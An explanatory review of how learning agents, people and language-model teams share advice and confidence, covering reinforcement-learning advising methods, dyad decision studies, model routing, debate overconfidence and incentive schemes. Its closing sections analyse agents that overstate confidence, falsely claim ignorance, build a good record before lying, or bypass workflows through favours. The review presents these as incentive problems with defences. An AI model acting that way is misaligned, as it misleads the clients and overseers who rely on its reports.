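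Ba, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a task that exposes this weakness. Agents can collect stones worth 0.3 points each, or stay at a gold mine for ten steps, losing one point per step, and then receive 30 points. An agent that leaves the mine after nine steps has lost nine points and learns that mining is bad. Most agents therefore learn to collect stones first, and with AdHocTD the experienced stone collectors pass this habit on to the rest of the team.

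Ba and colleagues propose an alternative in which an adviser names both the action it considers best and the one it considers worst. The asker shifts its own probabilities part of the way towards the adviser's, then continues to explore but rules out some of the least promising actions. Advisers answer only if they have seen the situation more often than the asker or expect more reward from it.

In the easier version of the mining task, these agents matched AdHocTD's performance in half as many practice rounds and then surpassed it. Across three experiments, they used between 8% and 33.5% of the asking budget that AdHocTD agents used. Agents that shared only their worst actions did better than agents that shared only their best, so warnings seemed to help more than recommendations. However, Ba and colleagues acknowledge that strict obedience is faster when the best strategy is obvious.

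In another of their tasks, advice can be harmful even when it would suit the adviser. Four agents had to divide their time between cleaning a river and picking apples, which grow only if the river is clean enough. Agents without advice sometimes switched back and forth between the two jobs, and AdHocTD made this worse. Advisers recommend what they would do themselves, which can be wrong because a team needs some members to do something different.

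#### Measuring novelty and uncertainty

Counting visits also fails when there are so many possible situations that an agent almost never sees the same one twice. Every count then stays near zero, so all the agents ask for advice and none of them gives it. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) lets agents use advice from a slightly different situation. In its example, a rescue robot sees which of the eight cells around it contain obstacles, and a robot that has visited a place differing in only one cell can advise it. This makes advice available more often, but the advised move may lead into the cell that differs.

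*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) replaces the count with a novelty detector made of two neural networks. The first has random connections that never change. The second learns to copy the first network's output, but only for situations the agent has trained on, so the copying error is small in familiar kinds of situation and large in new ones. An agent asks for advice when its error is above 10 and gives it when its error is below 3.

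The method had little effect in a team of three agents with different amounts of earlier training. After 10,000 rounds, the team scored 0.87 without advice and between 0.86 and 0.88 with it, depending on the version. The method helped more when each agent had trained on a different kind of layout and so knew something the others did not. With a budget of 5,000, it raised the score after 15,000 rounds from 0.66 to 0.75 and the final score from 0.86 to 0.89.

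A novelty detector measures familiarity, so a more direct method is for an agent to ask for advice when its epistemic uncertainty is high, for instance when its own estimates of future reward disagree. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) found that asking when uncertain worked better in a grid world and the video game Pong than asking at random, receiving advice only in important situations, or receiving none.

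But an agent can stop being uncertain without learning the right answer. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) tested this with a teacher that became available only after the student had practised alone for the first 25,000 of its 100,000 steps. By then, the student had settled into poor behaviour that no longer registered as new or uncertain. Students that relied on novelty or uncertainty ignored the teacher and failed to improve.

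To solve this, they trained the novelty detector only on situations in which the student had received advice. The detector then measured whether the student had received advice about a situation, regardless of how often it had been there without advice. With this change, the student learned from the teacher that arrived late. The researchers also compared the methods on five simplified Atari games, with a teacher available from the start. The table shows average final scores relative to a student that asked at every step until its budget ran out.

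| When the student asks | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% | −33.0% |
| At random | +5.6% | +15.9% |
| When it is uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% |
| When the situation is new | +17.0% | +10.8% |
| When it has had little advice on the situation | +20.3% | +17.1% |

The choice of signal mattered less with the larger budget, where asking at random did almost as well as the best method. Too much advice can also slow learning, because a student that always follows its teacher gets little practice making its own choices. The researchers tuned the last three methods for the smaller budget. The teacher was a trained agent whose behaviour never changed, so these results don't show how well the signals would work among learners that are all still making mistakes.

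### Pooling two judgements

An agent can combine advice with its own judgement, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) studied how well pairs of people do this. Each pair saw two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each member first chose alone which display they thought contained that patch, and if they disagreed, they discussed it and made a joint choice.

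The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how sharply a person's choices respond to a difference in contrast. They compared four models of what the members, with sensitivities s₁ and s₂, might tell each other:

- They share only their choices and settle disagreements by a coin flip. The pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/2.
- They learn from feedback who is better and follow that person. The pair's sensitivity is the larger of s₁ and s₂.
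- They share how confident they are. The pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.
- They share what they saw and, separately, how reliable it is. The pair's sensitivity is √(s₁² + s₂²).

The formula for sharing confidence assumes that each member sees the true difference in contrast plus some noise, and that confidence is the size of what they saw divided by their usual noise. If each member's sensitivity, s₁ or s₂, is 1 divided by their noise, a true difference D produces average signals of s₁D and s₂D, each with a noise of 1. Adding the two signals gives an average of (s₁ + s₂)D with a noise of √2.

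The pair therefore beats its better member only if (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is larger than that member's sensitivity, which means the weaker member must be more than √2 − 1 times (about 41%) as sensitive as the better one. The table gives the predictions when the better member has a sensitivity of 1.

| Weaker member | Coin flip | Follow the better member | Share confidence | Share evidence and reliability |
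|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Sharing confidence can make a pair worse than its better member because the sum of their confidences contains as much noise from the weaker member as from the better one. If the pair knew both sensitivities, it could multiply each person's confidence by their sensitivity before adding the two. This would give the result in the last column, which is never worse than the better member alone.

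The confidence model fitted the experimental results best. In 15 pairs with similar abilities, the pair did significantly better than its better member. In a second experiment with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to some of the displays. When only one member's display was noisy, the advantage disappeared, and most pairs whose weaker member fell below the 40% mark did worse than their better member. In further experiments, pairs gained nothing when they could share only their choices, but they still gained when they could talk, even if they never learned the right answers.

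The second experiment may understate how well unequal pairs can do, because the noise changed at random from trial to trial and neither member could learn whose view was unreliable. Two agents with a record of each other's past answers could learn this and weight the advice accordingly.

#### Later findings

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that people can gain from pooling their answers without discussion. He paired participants who had done a similar task alone and, for each question, took the answer of the more confident member. He first adjusted the confidence ratings to give everyone the same average and spread, which kept habitually confident people from dominating. The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better members. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%.

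The rule of choosing the more confident answer fails on questions that most people get wrong. When Koriat used comparisons of lines and shapes that misled most participants, the better member of each pair of people was right 26.6% of the time, while the more confident answers were right 19.9% of the time and the less confident ones 31.9%. Koriat's explanation is that confidence follows how widely people share an answer, and widely shared answers are usually, but not always, right. For example, people who think that Sydney is the capital of Australia tend to be surer than those who correctly choose Canberra.

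Another difficulty is that the same stated confidence can reflect very different uncertainty in different people, as many studies cited in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* found. Partners can partly overcome this through confidence matching, in which their confidence ratings become more alike as they work together. According to earlier studies reviewed in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026), matching works best when partners have similar abilities and brings smaller gains when they don't.

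Blanchard and colleagues also tested 105 pairs on general knowledge. Accuracy improved most when partners talked, but matching did not explain those gains. Matching predicted improvement only when partners could see each other's answers and ratings without talking. This suggests that people exchange something more useful than ratings when they talk, such as their reasons.

Pairs can also choose well and still misjudge how much to bet on their joint answer. In an experiment described in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, people bet on their answers. If one member had bet 3 on the first option and the other 1 on the second, the pair typically bet about 2 on the first. They would have earned significantly more by always betting the maximum on their joint choice.

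### Teams of language models

A developer can let a small, cheap language model answer most questions and pass the ones it is unsure about to a stronger model. The benefit depends on how well the stronger model does on the questions it receives, which are usually harder than average.

Suppose a small model would get 70 of 100 questions right on its own. It hands the 40 it is least sure about, 20 of which it would have got right, to a stronger model, and gets 50 of the other 60 right. The stronger model can answer 90 of the 100 correctly, so it might be expected to get 36 of the 40 right, for a total of 86. But if all 10 of its errors fall among those 40, it gets only 30 right and the total is 80. This is plausible, since different models often fail on the same questions.

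The small model also has to choose the right questions to pass on, and in Ackerman's delegation game some models delegated too rarely and others too often. If the answer with the highest reported confidence is always used, a model that reports 95% every time would have its answer chosen in most disagreements. Koriat's adjustment was meant to solve this problem. A developer can first use past results to convert each model's confidence figures to a common scale.

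#### Learning when to turn to a person

If all the models in a team lack the same fact, they can't supply it by consulting each other. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, a paper from March, train a policy for deciding when such a team should turn to a human expert. In each round, every model sees the question, its own latest answer and the answers of the others. It can also receive simple cues about how far the models agree and whether they are making progress. It then chooses one of three actions:

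- endorse an answer that another model has already given;
- write a new answer;
- defer to the human expert and adopt the expert's answer.

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a small penalty for writing a new answer and a larger one for deferring to the expert. Suppose the penalties are 0.1 and 0.3, and the chances of being right are 60% for an existing answer, 65% for a new one and 95% for the expert's. The expected rewards are then 0.60, 0.55 and 0.65, so the model should defer. If the existing answer's chance of being right rises to 70%, the model should endorse it instead.

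During training, the method compares the reward for each action with the average for all three and makes the better actions more likely. It also turns each expert answer into a training example, so the models may not need to ask about the same kind of problem again. The calculations in earlier sections did not include this future benefit of asking.

Yang and colleagues report that the method did better than other multi-agent systems on tests of mathematics and general problem solving. Its performance depends on its assumptions about the expert, however, and it applies the same penalty for deferring on the hundredth question as on the first, although a real expert gets tired. The policy may also wrongly rely on agreement among the models when they all share the same error, as in Koriat's experiments.

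#### Debates

Some developers have models debate a question, hoping that each will notice weaknesses in its own position. This requires models to lower their confidence when they meet a good counterargument. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether they do. Ten models took part in 60 three-round debates and privately rated their chance of winning after each round.

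Only one side can win a debate, so the two models' confidence in winning should average 50%. But it started at an average of about 73% and rose to 83% by the last round. In 62% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance. Confidence rose even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, though only to 57%.

Because the ratings were private, the models were probably not bluffing to impress an opponent or a judge. They may have become overconfident because they spent each round arguing for their own side, much as long reasoning can make a model more confident in its first guess. The study measured confidence in winning, so it doesn't show that models would become equally overconfident about a fact while trying to find the right answer together. People show a similar tendency even when they cooperate. In several studies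 that Blanchard and colleagues review, working in a group raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

### When interests differ

AdHocTD agents have no reason to mislead each other, because they all receive the same reward or want the same outcome. Da Silva and colleagues note that self-interested agents would need a way to decide whom to trust. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that goodwill between agents can also cause problems, because the favours agents do for one another can bypass agreed workflows.

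Suppose two agents race to finish a count, only the first gets paid, and one of them knows which of two files contains the cut-off. If its rival believed its advice, the informed agent would do best to name the wrong file. If the rival expected this and opened the file the informed agent didn't name, the informed agent would do better to name the right one. Neither agent can settle on a fixed rule without the other exploiting it, so the rival might as well ignore the advice.

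Interests are rarely this opposed, but smaller conflicts also distort what agents report about their knowledge. An agent that wants a job has reason to overstate its confidence, and one that wants to avoid work has reason to say "I don't know" when it does know. If AdHocTD agents had separate interests, one that never answered would still receive advice from the others. In Ye and colleagues' method, a selfish agent would have even more reason to stay silent, because asking and answering draw on the same budget and each answer would leave it with one fewer question to ask.

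#### Penalties

Under the Brier penalty described earlier, an agent that states a confidence of q when the true chance is p loses, on average, (q − p)² more points than if it had stated p. This keeps the agent honest only if it has nothing else to gain from being believed.

Suppose a client hires any agent that states at least 80% confidence, and being hired is worth 0.2 points to the agent. The client later checks and scores every applicant's answer, hired or not. An agent with a 60% chance of being right loses only 0.04 points on average by claiming 80%, so it gains by exaggerating. If the client makes the penalty ten times larger, the same claim loses 0.4 points and is no longer worthwhile. Agents whose true chance is between about 66% and 80% would still exaggerate, but their claims would be closer to the truth.

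The client could also reward the agent by results, using the earlier scoring, in which a right count earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Only an agent with more than a 75% chance of being right would gain on average from taking the job, whatever confidence it reported. Both schemes require that the client eventually find out which counts were right and be able to impose a loss on the agent.

#### Track records

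A client that can't penalize an adviser for misleading it can still stop using that adviser. Suppose honest advisers are right 90% of the time and dishonest ones 60%. If the client checks 20 answers from each adviser and keeps only advisers with at least 16 right, it will reject about 95% of the dishonest advisers and wrongly reject about 4% of the honest ones. If it checked fewer answers, it would keep more dishonest advisers, reject more honest ones, or both.

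A record also gives the adviser a reason to stay honest if it expects to be asked again. Suppose each honest answer earns it 1 point, and after each answer there is a 90% chance of another request. By staying honest, it can expect to earn 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9 points from future requests. If a lie would certainly end the relationship, lying is worthwhile only if it earns more than 9 extra points now. If the client detects only half of all lies, lying is worthwhile for anything over 4.5 extra points.

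An adviser could build up a good record on minor questions and lie when the stakes are high. An agent that can start again under a new name also has little to lose by lying. Records also do little to expose false claims of ignorance, because a client that hears "I don't know" has no answer to check. To detect the lie, the client would have to notice that the adviser often answers similar questions correctly when it benefits from doing so.

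Some advisers may try to do harm even if nobody ever asks them again. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work that placed malicious agents among the learners to give false advice. Its defence used a technique from data privacy to limit how much false advice could affect the others' learning, rather than trying to make the malicious agents honest. Limiting each adviser's influence also protects an agent from advisers who are honest but mistaken, as in the gold-mining task.
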